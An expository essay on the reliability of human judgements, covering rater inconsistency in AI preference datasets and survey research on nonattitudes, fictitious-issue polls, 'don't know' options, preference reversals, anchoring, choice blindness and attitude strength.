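Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of these judgements may not be preferences. They searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who had judged the same or similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for replies from AI systems. In the part of PluriHarms they used, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar items, and called a rater inconsistent if their two scores differed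 by at least 15 points.

By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent). The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7 per cent in PluriHarms. The median for PRISM is much higher than the overall rate, which can happen if a few people rated many pairs and were mostly consistent.

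These percentages are hard to compare with the 23 per cent who reversed a choice, because a rater who moves from 70 to 85 has not changed sides. The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, one request was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. The other three pairs are a fairer test because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two requests to mean the same thing. On those, 29.2 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7 per cent by more than 30.

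Even there, wording can matter. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two as equally dangerous, and an expert would probably agree. But someone who knows little about reactors might take the second for a question about efficient engineering. In that case the rater had a settled view about sabotage but didn't recognise the second request as sabotage.

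PRISM allows a stricter test because some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues took this as a nonattitude, since a routine greeting gives people little to have a preference about. The rater may instead have thought the greeting was fine every time but not known what number to give it. Tourangeau and his colleagues would place that problem in the last step of answering, when people fit a judgement to the available answers.

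Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had given identical material scores at least 15 points apart:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
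| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The 57 per cent figure applies only to these 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose because the scores were inconsistent. The table leaves out everyone who gave the same material similar scores, so it doesn't show how common nonattitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by content. They report that every inconsistency on generic material was a nonattitude, but this follows largely from their definition of a nonattitude as a response to material that offers no plausible basis for a preference. The examples do show that such ratings exist in training data.

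### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

In PluriHarms, the errors in noisy ratings did not seem to cancel out, which makes the noise matter more. Raters whose inconsistency was below the median scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than raters above it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests.

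This shows that the choice of raters can change what a model learns, but not that the remaining raters were right. People who score nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent because their scores can't vary much, and will also have high average scores. That alone could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Removing raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the 18.6 per cent needs comparing with that baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better models.

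They also respond to several objections, including that raters may just be careless. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content and wording of what people rate. The second point is stronger than the first, because passing an attention check is weak evidence that someone was paying attention to a different question. Jenke and King found that between about 30 and nearly 100 per cent of people passed common attention checks, depending on the check, and that people's results on the same check often changed within a single survey.

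Developers might handle the problem with better statistical models that allow some raters or items to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but argue that different kinds of inconsistency call for different remedies. They say developers should discard nonattitudes, rewrite confusing tasks, and interpret constructed preferences with caution. This is sensible if developers can tell the cases apart, but they rarely can from repeated ratings alone. To classify the 44 cases, the researchers had to judge what a person could reasonably have a preference about.

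They answer the objection that repeated ratings cost too much by saying that developers could repeat only a small share of items. They also expect human judgements to remain important in safety training and evaluation, even if developers rely more on other methods. They concede that larger studies are needed to find out how widespread the problem is and how much it affects finished models.

Ghafouri and colleagues take a position on random choice close to Jenke and King's. They think it can be reasonable to train a model on a weak preference, such as a rater preferring one answer to another in 75 per cent of contexts. But a rater with no preference also produces a percentage. The three scores for the greeting average 53, and more scores would make that average more precise without showing whether the rater cares how an AI system says hello.

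## Opinions on fictitious and obscure issues, and the "don't know" option

Survey researchers can tell that an answer is a nonattitude if they ask about something that does not exist. Nobody can hold a lasting evaluation of an imaginary law, so anyone who supports or opposes it is giving a pseudo-opinion.

The most famous imaginary law is the Metallic Metals Act. Sam Gill, a market researcher, asked Americans about it and published the result in *Tide* magazine in March 1947. People could say that the act would be a good move for the United States, a good thing but a matter for individual states to decide, all right for foreign countries but not needed at home, or of no value. Gill reported that 70 per cent gave an opinion.

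His article did not state how many people he asked, who they were, or how hard the interviewers pressed them. Schuman and Presser later looked for documentation of the study, found none, and concluded that the story was an anecdote. The four options also did not include "don't know". The 70 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how common pseudo-opinions are, and better-documented studies have produced much lower figures.

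### The controlled studies

In 1978 George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati made up a law called the Public Affairs Act of 1975. *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (Brookings, 2017) reports that interviewers told people that "some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed" and asked whether they agreed. Smith reports that 33 per cent of this Cincinnati-area sample agreed or disagreed. When interviewers began with an opinion filter, which explicitly lets people say they have no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten.

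Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real bills, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and the Monetary Control Act, so obscure that almost nobody could have known about them. Between 26 and 31 per cent gave an opinion. When the question ended with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue", only about one in ten did. The drawback of using real bills is that a few people, such as grain exporters, might know about them.

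Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith's *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) reused names from earlier research for two invented British bills, one on monetary control and one on agricultural trade. In August 2006, interviewers visited about 2,100 people across Britain, told each that Parliament was considering one of the bills, and showed them a card with five answers from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", including a middle option but no "don't know". Only 15 per cent took a side on monetary control and 11 per cent on agricultural trade. Between a fifth and a quarter chose the middle option, which Sturgis and Smith think many people used to avoid admitting ignorance. Interviewers told people who said "don't know" that the bill was invented, but didn't tell those who had given an opinion, to avoid embarrassing them.

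| Study | Issue | Took a side without a filter | Took a side with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues, Cincinnati area | Invented Public Affairs Act | 33% | About 10% |
| Schuman and Presser, United States | Two real but obscure bills | 26–31% | About 10% |
| Sturgis and Smith, Britain | Two invented bills, with a middle option | 11–15% | Not tested |

On ordinary survey questions, people who did not finish high school are typically two to three times as likely as college graduates to give no opinion. Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, found the opposite in the American studies of obscure and invented laws, where less educated people were more likely to take a side. They may have been more confused about the issue, readier to guess, or under more pressure to hide their ignorance. The difference almost disappeared when the question had a filter, which suggests it came mainly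 from how free people felt to decline to answer.

Sturgis and Smith found no effect of education on whether people in Britain gave pseudo-opinions. People who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give one, but people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to. On the trade bill, each step up in stated interest multiplied the odds of taking a side by about 2.5, enough to raise a 5 per cent chance to about 12 per cent. The effect was larger when interviewers asked about political interest first, probably because people who had just claimed to be interested felt they ought to have a view. UnHerd (2021) reports a related study in which Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green asked people whether they had heard of new political parties, some of them fictitious, and found that paying close attention to politics did not guarantee accurate answers.

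### Guessing an answer or guessing a meaning

On Converse's account, people who take a side on a law they don't know are choosing more or less at random. But they may instead guess what the law does and judge it on that basis. Smith gives the example of someone who wants to curb inflation, assumes from the name that the Monetary Control Act would do so, and therefore supports it. The reasoning makes sense, but the act was about bank regulation. People could also confuse the law with a real one they do know, though Smith found that this was rare.

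The side people take is more useful for separating these accounts than who answers, because someone who feels pressure to answer might either pick a side at random or guess at a meaning. As Erikson reasoned about the Michigan panel, random answers should be unrelated to people's other views, whereas answers based on a guessed meaning should be consistent with them.

Several results support the second account. Answers about Schuman and Presser's bills correlated with confidence in government, and people's remarks to interviewers showed that they took the questions to be about real issues. In Britain, those who took a side favoured the monetary bill by two to one but split evenly on the trade bill, whereas politeness should have tilted both in the same direction. Labour supporters were also significantly more likely to back the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that people took it to be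 about aid and debt relief for poor countries, then a prominent issue.

Party differences on the monetary bill were not statistically significant. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people read a wider range of meanings into its name, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Researchers could use the same explanation to excuse almost any failure to find a pattern.

The even split in Cincinnati also suggests that most of the answers were not polite guesses. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews experiments in which people had to guess which answer an experimenter had in mind, without hearing any question. They guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree". If most people in Cincinnati had been guessing in this way, more of them should have agreed than disagreed that the act needed repealing.

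Later versions of the question added a politician or party. In 1995 the *Washington Post* told people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 43 per cent gave an opinion. Democrats tended to agree with Clinton and Republicans to disagree. Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, describes a British experiment by the polling company YouGov, in which some people heard no party's position and others heard that either Conservative or Labour politicians wanted repeal. With no party mentioned, 18 per cent of the public gave an opinion, split evenly, and men were twice as likely as women to do so. Labour voters responded strongly to the party cues:

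| What Labour voters were told | For repeal | Against repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No party's position | 12% | 11% |
| Some Conservative politicians want repeal | 10% | 24% |
| Some Labour politicians want repeal | 19% | 4% |

Jones warns that these groups were small, but people who answered without regard to the question would not have moved in this way. The experiment is less informative about people who heard no party's position. They may have guessed at random, and might have used a cue if they had heard one.

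Opinions based on an imagined meaning are harder to detect than random ones. Smith expects them to fit people's other views and to be fairly consistent over time, because the general disposition behind them lasts. Researchers using a panel survey could therefore mistake them for settled attitudes towards the law. An AI aggregator that knew people's parties could predict many of the answers in the *Washington Post* poll, but its predictions would reflect what people thought of Clinton rather than the law.

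### What a "don't know" option removes

A filter cut the number of pseudo-opinions by about two-thirds in the American studies. All opinions about an invented law are meaningless, so a filter could only help in those studies. On a real issue, it might also remove opinions that people actually hold, so the reduction alone doesn't justify including a filter in every survey.

Smith reports that offering "don't know" typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In 1978, the General Social Survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said "don't know" was 4.7 per cent when interviewers did not mention that option and 22.4 per cent when they did.

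The size of the rise in "don't know" answers does not show how many of the people who switched had real opinions. Suppose 95 out of 100 people take a side without the option. If 25 of them have no attitude, 17 of those people might switch to "don't know" when it is offered, along with 8 who have real opinions. If only 15 have no attitude, 10 of them might switch, along with 15 people who have real opinions. Researchers would see a rise of 25 points in both cases.

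Krosnick explains why people with opinions might say "don't know". It takes effort to go carefully through the four steps that Tourangeau and Rasinski described, so some people satisfice, which means they settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. In the weak form, they go through all the steps carelessly. In the strong form, they skip searching their memories and forming a judgement, and might instead agree with whatever the interviewer said, pick the middle of a scale, choose at random, or say "don't know". Satisficing should be most common when questions are difficult, when people find such thinking hard, and when they have little motivation.

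People who choose "don't know" tend to know and care less about the subject. This fits satisficing, but we would also expect it if they had no opinion. The effects of motivation are better evidence of satisficing. People choose "don't know" more often towards the end of a questionnaire, when they are tired, and less often when researchers give them incentives to think carefully. Their attitudes are unlikely to disappear during a questionnaire, so the increase towards the end probably reflects reduced effort.

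If filters mainly removed random answers, the remaining answers should be more reliable. Under the black-and-white model, when 70 of 100 people have fixed views and 30 toss coins, the correlation between two interviews on an evenly split question is 0.70. Removing 20 of the coin-tossers would raise the correlation to 70/80, or about 0.88. The studies Krosnick reviews found no improvement in reliability, and answers generally did not become better at predicting each other. When researchers asked people who had chosen "no opinion" to give one anyway, their answers were valid and helped to predict other things about them.

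This is good evidence that filters don't mostly remove random answers. It is weaker evidence that they remove attitudes towards the specific policy, because people who judge an unfamiliar policy by their party loyalty or general trust in government could also give consistent and predictive answers. Removing those answers would not make the survey look more reliable, even though the respondents had never thought about the policy.

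Some people say "don't know" because they are ambivalent. Smith found that in the 1956 Michigan survey, an average of 60 per cent of those who took no side on an issue had no opinion, while 34 per cent chose "not sure, it depends". In a national survey about wind energy, interviewers classified 45 per cent of the "don't know" answers as ambivalent. Smith also found that on seven policy questions in the Michigan panel, "no opinion" was 12.2 percentage points more common among the less educated, but "not sure, it depends" was 3.4 points more common among the better educated.

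Survey designers could offer separate answers for people who have not thought about an issue and people who see both sides. A single "don't know" option would put Vincent Sartori, who had several conflicting views on guaranteed incomes, in the same group as someone who had never considered the idea. Excluding everyone who answers "don't know" can also change the overall result.

### Careless and insincere answers

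Many surveys now take place online, where participants have no interviewer to impress. They may click through without reading, especially if they are paid, or give silly answers for fun. Someone who clicks at random is as likely to "support" an invented law as a real one, but this does not show that they lack attitudes on issues they do read about.

It is hard to say how common inattention is. Jenke and King found that the share of people who pass an attention check depends heavily on the check, and a demanding one may also fail people who read most questions properly but missed one instruction.

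Random clicking can't explain the results from Cincinnati or from Sturgis and Smith's survey, since interviewers asked those questions directly. It could explain some of the answers in YouGov's experiment, but people who don't read a question can't respond to the party named in it. Suppose careless Labour voters ignored the cue and those who took a side split evenly. Only 4 per cent of Labour voters opposed repeal when told that Labour politicians wanted it, so at most about 8 per cent took a side carelessly. That is roughly a third of the 23 per cent who gave an opinion when no party was mentioned. This estimate is rough because the groups were small, and it would be too low if careless people tended to choose "for" because it came first.

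Asking about the invented law twice would help distinguish these people. Those who answer at random should switch half the time, while those who have imagined a meaning for the law should mostly repeat their answer. People who answered as a joke would be harder to identify, since they might remember their answer and repeat it.

### From invented laws to real ones

People's answers about invented laws show that some will take a side without having an attitude on the issue. The studies do not show that a third of the answers in ordinary polls are also meaningless. The share who took a side ranged from 11 to 43 per cent, depending partly on the answer options and on whether the question named a politician. Most people have heard something about prominent real issues and have less need to guess, but they may also find it more embarrassing to admit that they have no view.

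Researchers have also tested what people know about the real issues on which they give opinions. Smith describes a survey of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, published in 1956, in which between 14 and 47 per cent of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion. In a later Gallup poll, 96 per cent of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25 per cent did not know whether it was balanced and another 8 per cent wrongly thought that it was. Of those who called a balanced budget very important, 65 per cent knew that the budget was unbalanced, compared with 85 per cent of those who called it unimportant.

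A name can affect people's answers even when the law is real. Brookings reports that in September 2013, 37 per cent of Americans disapproved of the Affordable Care Act and 46 per cent disapproved of "Obamacare", which is the same law. Some people may have been reacting to President Obama's name, as respondents did to Clinton's in the *Washington Post* poll. Others may have had a view of the law but not recognised its official title.

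Lack of knowledge does not prove that someone has no attitude. In Smith's example, a believer in free markets does not know the current minimum wage but opposes raising it because they object to any minimum wage in principle. Another conservative might not know what a minimum wage is, but oppose raising it because an "increase" sounds like more government. Both would give the interviewer the same answer, but Smith thinks it may be fair to say that the second person has an attitude towards government and none towards the minimum wage.

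## Experiments in which asking creates or changes the opinion

When a conservative opposes a minimum-wage "increase" because it sounds like more government, that person is deriving an answer from a general value. In 1991 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked how many of the values people report are derived this way. At one extreme, people hold articulated values, meaning a ready view on anything a researcher might ask. At the other, they hold only a few basic values, such as wanting clean air or low taxes, and must derive the rest. Fischhoff thought most topics fell somewhere in between. In *Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (2006), he treats deriving a specific value from more basic ones as a separate step between understanding a question and expressing an answer.

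In 1992, Timothy Wilson and Sara Hodges described attitudes as temporary constructions that people build from a sample of their thoughts and feelings, much as in Zaller's model.

Asking a question might reveal an opinion that a person already had, or lead the person to assemble one while answering. It might also leave the person with a new, lasting opinion. These possibilities need different tests, because an assembled answer may be gone by the next day. Researchers test for assembly by asking for the same preference in two ways that should give the same result. They have to question the same people again later to find out whether asking created a lasting opinion.

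### Choosing a bet and pricing it

If someone prefers one bet to another, they should choose it and also put a higher price on it. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this with pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest win, and the other offered a low chance of a large one. In their most careful experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round.

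Lichtenstein and Slovic also transcribed an interview with a student who had judged this pair:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss otherwise | Average value | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | 400 points | 100 points | 386 points | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 385 points | 500, 650, 550 |

Each of the three times, he chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher. A researcher who repeated only the choice or only the pricing would have concluded that he had a firm preference.

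His answers also meant that an experimenter could take his points without playing a bet. The experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after hearing how they could lose points this way. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

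In an earlier experiment with imaginary bets, 73 per cent of 173 students reversed their preference on every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, asking a higher price for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). For one pair of bets there, 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

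Random mistakes can't explain these results. Suppose that each person really prefers the safe bet with probability *p*, and makes random errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of cases in which both methods favour the safe bet, *d* the share in which both favour the long shot, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of mismatch. Then:

*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

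The left side can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. The right side was 0.29 in the experiment with 173 students and also exceeded 0.25 in the other two experiments. Random errors should also produce mismatches in both directions. The 173 students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 per cent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and do not reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. One could therefore argue, much as Achen did about vague questions, that people know which bet they prefer and that pricing distorts that preference. A later experiment, reported in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, fits that argument fairly well. Nearly two-thirds of the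 reversals came from people overpricing the long shot; that is, they named a price for it but would have chosen a smaller amount of cash over the bet. But "overpricing" here means only that the price disagrees with the choice, and Slovic points out that the label does not make choice the true measure.

### Orderly answers around an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then what was the most they would pay. Some of the answers could lead to a real purchase.

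Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95 per cent valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. Both groups offered about twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, so a market researcher who studied only one group would have thought its preferences were sensible and consistent.

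Students may not know what a keyboard is worth, so Ariely and colleagues next tested something people could judge for themselves. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. Both groups asked for more for longer noises, and the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

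In another experiment, the arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor, changed the price people put on the noise but not how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. This suggests that people had a view of the noise and lacked only a way to express it in money, but an anchor also affected people's answers in a version without money. In that version, people compared the noise with drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would endure an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

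Later replications suggest that these effects are less reliable than they first appeared. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak anchoring on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect. The evidence for preference reversals is stronger, because sceptical economists repeatedly tried to eliminate them and mostly failed.

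### When an answer stays

One of the noise experiments also tested whether people's first answer affects their later ones. Forty-four people heard three different noises, each with its own anchor. Half got anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order, and the other half got them in reverse. By the last noise everyone had seen all three anchors, and the people who had started low had just seen the highest one. They still asked for less, an average of 45 cents against 63. People's first price seems to have become a standard for their later ones, at least within the 25-minute session.

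Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have studied political and moral opinions by secretly altering people's answers and then asking them to explain the altered versions, a method called choice blindness. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick paper questionnaire that reversed two of each person's moral opinions. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) altered answers during a Swedish general election, on issues that divided the left and right coalitions. People detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes.

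Those experiments could not show whether the new positions lasted, because the researchers soon revealed the trick. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) delayed telling participants. They asked 140 people recruited on the university campus to mark their agreement with 12 policy statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers with the person, including those two. Someone who had marked 80 for free homework help for all pupils might see a mark at 25. Half the participants only had to read out their position, while the other half also had to explain it. Anyone could press a button to correct an answer.

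People corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week later, their opinions had shifted towards the false answers both times. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained themselves, and a second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People were assigned to the groups at random, so weaker initial opinions are unlikely to explain the difference. Giving reasons for a position apparently helped people to adopt it. In the second experiment, people with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

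This is the best evidence that an opinion can outlast the exchange that produced it. However, a week is a short time, and ordinary interviewers do not misreport people's answers back to them. The nearest everyday equivalent may be someone who picks a side almost at random and then has to justify it.

People who miss an alteration may still have had an attitude. They may assume that they misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that Argentines were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change, so some trace of the original view had survived. Their voting intentions did not change, unlike those in the Swedish election study. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made Americans see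 themselves, "at least momentarily", as more open to competing candidates.

In ordinary surveys too, earlier interviews may affect later answers, an effect called panel conditioning. In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire found that people's beliefs about logically related statements had become more consistent a week after he first asked about them. In 1987 Wolfgang Jagodzinski, Steffen Kühnel and Peter Schmidt found that answers in a German panel survey on attitudes towards foreign workers also became more consistent after the first interview. The questions may have prompted people to settle their opinions, or people may just have learned how to use the answer scale.

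Either way, conditioning can mislead researchers who use a panel to separate error from real change. Suppose that nobody's opinion changes, but reliability rises from 0.40 in the first wave to 0.50 in the second and third. The correlation between two waves is then the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.45 for any pair that includes the first wave and 0.50 for the last two. Achen's formula, which assumes equal error in every wave, gives a reliability of 0.50. The corrected correlation between the first two waves is therefore 0.89 instead of 1, so people seem to have changed their minds between the first two waves but not between the last two.

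### Does practice uncover a preference?

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit preference reversals. They listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier work, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed the discovered-preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to think carefully before their choices reflect them. On this view, most of the experiments described so far measured people's choices before those conditions were met.

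Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic reports that two teams finally eliminated reversals in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's idea also fits everyday experience, since people who buy the same groceries every week have had many chances to learn what they like. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers hold a middle position, which is that consumers construct their preferences when a product is new to them.

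But people can become consistent without discovering a preference they already had. A student who loses 150 points each time round the cycle can stop the losses by lowering his price for the long shot or by changing his choice. A better test of discovery is whether people who start from different arbitrary numbers reach the same value. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight people considered an anchor of either 10 cents or a dollar, then bid the payment they would accept to hear the noise. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not converge. For the longest noise, the average bid was 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups.

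The experiment with the strange noise is less damaging to Plott's account than it first looked, because nine rounds are not much practice and replications found weaker effects. His account remains plausible for things that people buy often and can judge for themselves. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* that people had no prior sense of whether some other experiences were good or bad, even after trying a sample.

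### From prices and gambles to public policy

Few of the conditions that Plott's account requires hold in public policy. A citizen cannot try two levels of government services, and loses nothing by giving a pollster inconsistent answers. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) place goods on a continuum from groceries, through cars and homes, to air quality and endangered species, which people have no experience of buying or selling. They argue that people can care strongly about such things without having a monetary value for them.

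One study asked people to compare deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for some people and $10,000 for others. The two groups gave almost the same multiples. They rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the $1 million loss and 0.89 times as serious as the $10,000 loss, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. People largely agreed on which deaths were worse, but the dollar values depended on the standard in the questionnaire.

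Most opinion surveys do not ask for prices, but an experiment on road safety suggests that they still face the problem. Slovic describes two programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost $55 million and was more expensive per life saved. When people chose between them, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the more expensive programme evidently did not think it worth $55 million. By this measure, only 4 per cent favoured the programme that saved more lives.

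Both groups presumably wanted fewer deaths and lower costs, which in Fischhoff's terms are basic values. They had no settled view of how much to spend to prevent a death, and the two tasks led them to different amounts. Training an AI aggregator on the choices would produce a large majority for the expensive programme, while training it on the other group's answers would produce almost unanimous opposition. More data of either kind would increase statistical confidence in that result without resolving the conflict between the two.

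Answers that do not depend on a trade-off seem to vary less with how the question is asked. *What's bad is easy*, a study of acts people consider taboo, found that people expressed disapproval consistently across several methods of asking. Similarly, the anchors in the noise experiments changed people's prices but not their ranking of annoyances.

For questions that do involve trade-offs, Gregory and colleagues want researchers to work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and help people build a value by considering each part of the decision in turn. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums in which West Germans did something similar for long-term energy policy. Participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with the values produced by the formal procedure, and they were eager to resolve the differences. An opinion built this way may be better considered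 than a quick answer to a pollster, but the people who hold it are no longer typical of the public, most of whom never attended a forum.

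## Attitude strength as a sign of a settled opinion

Interviewing everyone twice is expensive, so researchers have looked for signs in a single interview that an opinion will last. Psychologists call an attitude strong if it persists, resists persuasion, affects how a person thinks about new information, and guides their behaviour, a definition Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty proposed in 1995. It describes only what strong attitudes do, so recognising one in advance means relying on features that tend to go with strength.

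| Feature | What people can report | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much they care about the issue personally | Nothing, in Bassili's view |
| Certainty | How sure they are of what they think | Nothing, in Bassili's view |
| Knowledge | How much they say they know | Quiz scores, or how many facts they can list |
| Extremity | How extreme they consider their view | How far their answer is from the middle of the scale |
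| Ambivalence | Whether they have mixed feelings | Whether they rate both the good and the bad side highly |
| Speed | How easily they say the opinion comes to mind | The time between the end of the question and the start of the answer |

The psychologist John Bassili drew the distinction between the last two columns in 1996. Self-reports depend on what people believe about their own attitude, while the other measures come from how people behave when they use it. Miller and Peterson (2004), in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, report that Bassili's behavioural measures together predicted stability and resistance to counterarguments better than the matching self-reports did. But Allyson Holbrook and Krosnick later found that the two kinds of measure were virtually uncorrelated, even for the same feature, and predicted different outcomes. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010),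 in *Operative and meta-psychological manifestations of attitude accessibility*, therefore treat self-reported and measured answer speed as separate things.

The wording of a self-report matters too. Joanne Miller and Krosnick found that people who considered an issue important to them personally were more likely to write letters, give money and attend meetings about it. Considering it important for the country had no such effect.

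### Avoiding a circular argument

Researchers often say that a stable opinion has "crystallised". If their only evidence of crystallisation is that the opinion did not change, crystallisation cannot explain why. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, called crystallisation "more a metaphor than a concept" that researchers can readily measure. Miller and Peterson give a less obvious example of the same problem. If researchers infer how important an issue is to voters from how much it affects their choice of candidate, they cannot then use that importance to explain the choice.

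The solution is to measure the feature first and look for its effects later. In *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022) surveyed 477 British adults three times, at one-month intervals starting in December 2020, about precautions against COVID-19, such as wearing a face covering. They measured eight features of people's attitudes in the first survey, then tested whether the attitudes were the same a month later and whether people had acted on them.

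The table gives their results for four self-reported features, each on a seven-point scale. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Feature | Odds of a stable attitude, per extra point on the feature | Odds of full compliance, per extra point of favourable attitude (feature low) | The same (feature high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | × 2.25 | × 1.28 | × 1.74 |
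| Importance | × 2.08 | × 0.91 (not significant) | × 1.32 |
| Knowledge | × 1.78 | × 1.66 | × 1.98 |
| Conflicted thoughts and feelings | × 0.64 | × 2.01 | × 1.66 |

Doubling the odds of having a stable attitude would raise a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent. When all eight features were included in one model, importance was the best predictor of stability. It was also the only feature that still strengthened the link between attitudes and behaviour after Conner and colleagues controlled for stability.

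These results avoid the circularity, but the scale may have inflated them. Attitudes averaged 6.1 out of 7, and someone who gives everything the top rating will look stable and will probably also call everything important. Favourability in the first survey correlated with stability at 0.49, more strongly than importance (0.42) or certainty (0.38) did, and the models of stability did not control for it.

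Evidence from politics is more mixed. In *The Role of Attitude Importance in Social Evaluation*, Krosnick (1988) noted that earlier research gave little support to the idea that people choosing a candidate give more weight to the policy attitudes that are important to them. His own analysis supported the idea, but Miller and Peterson cite other studies that did not.

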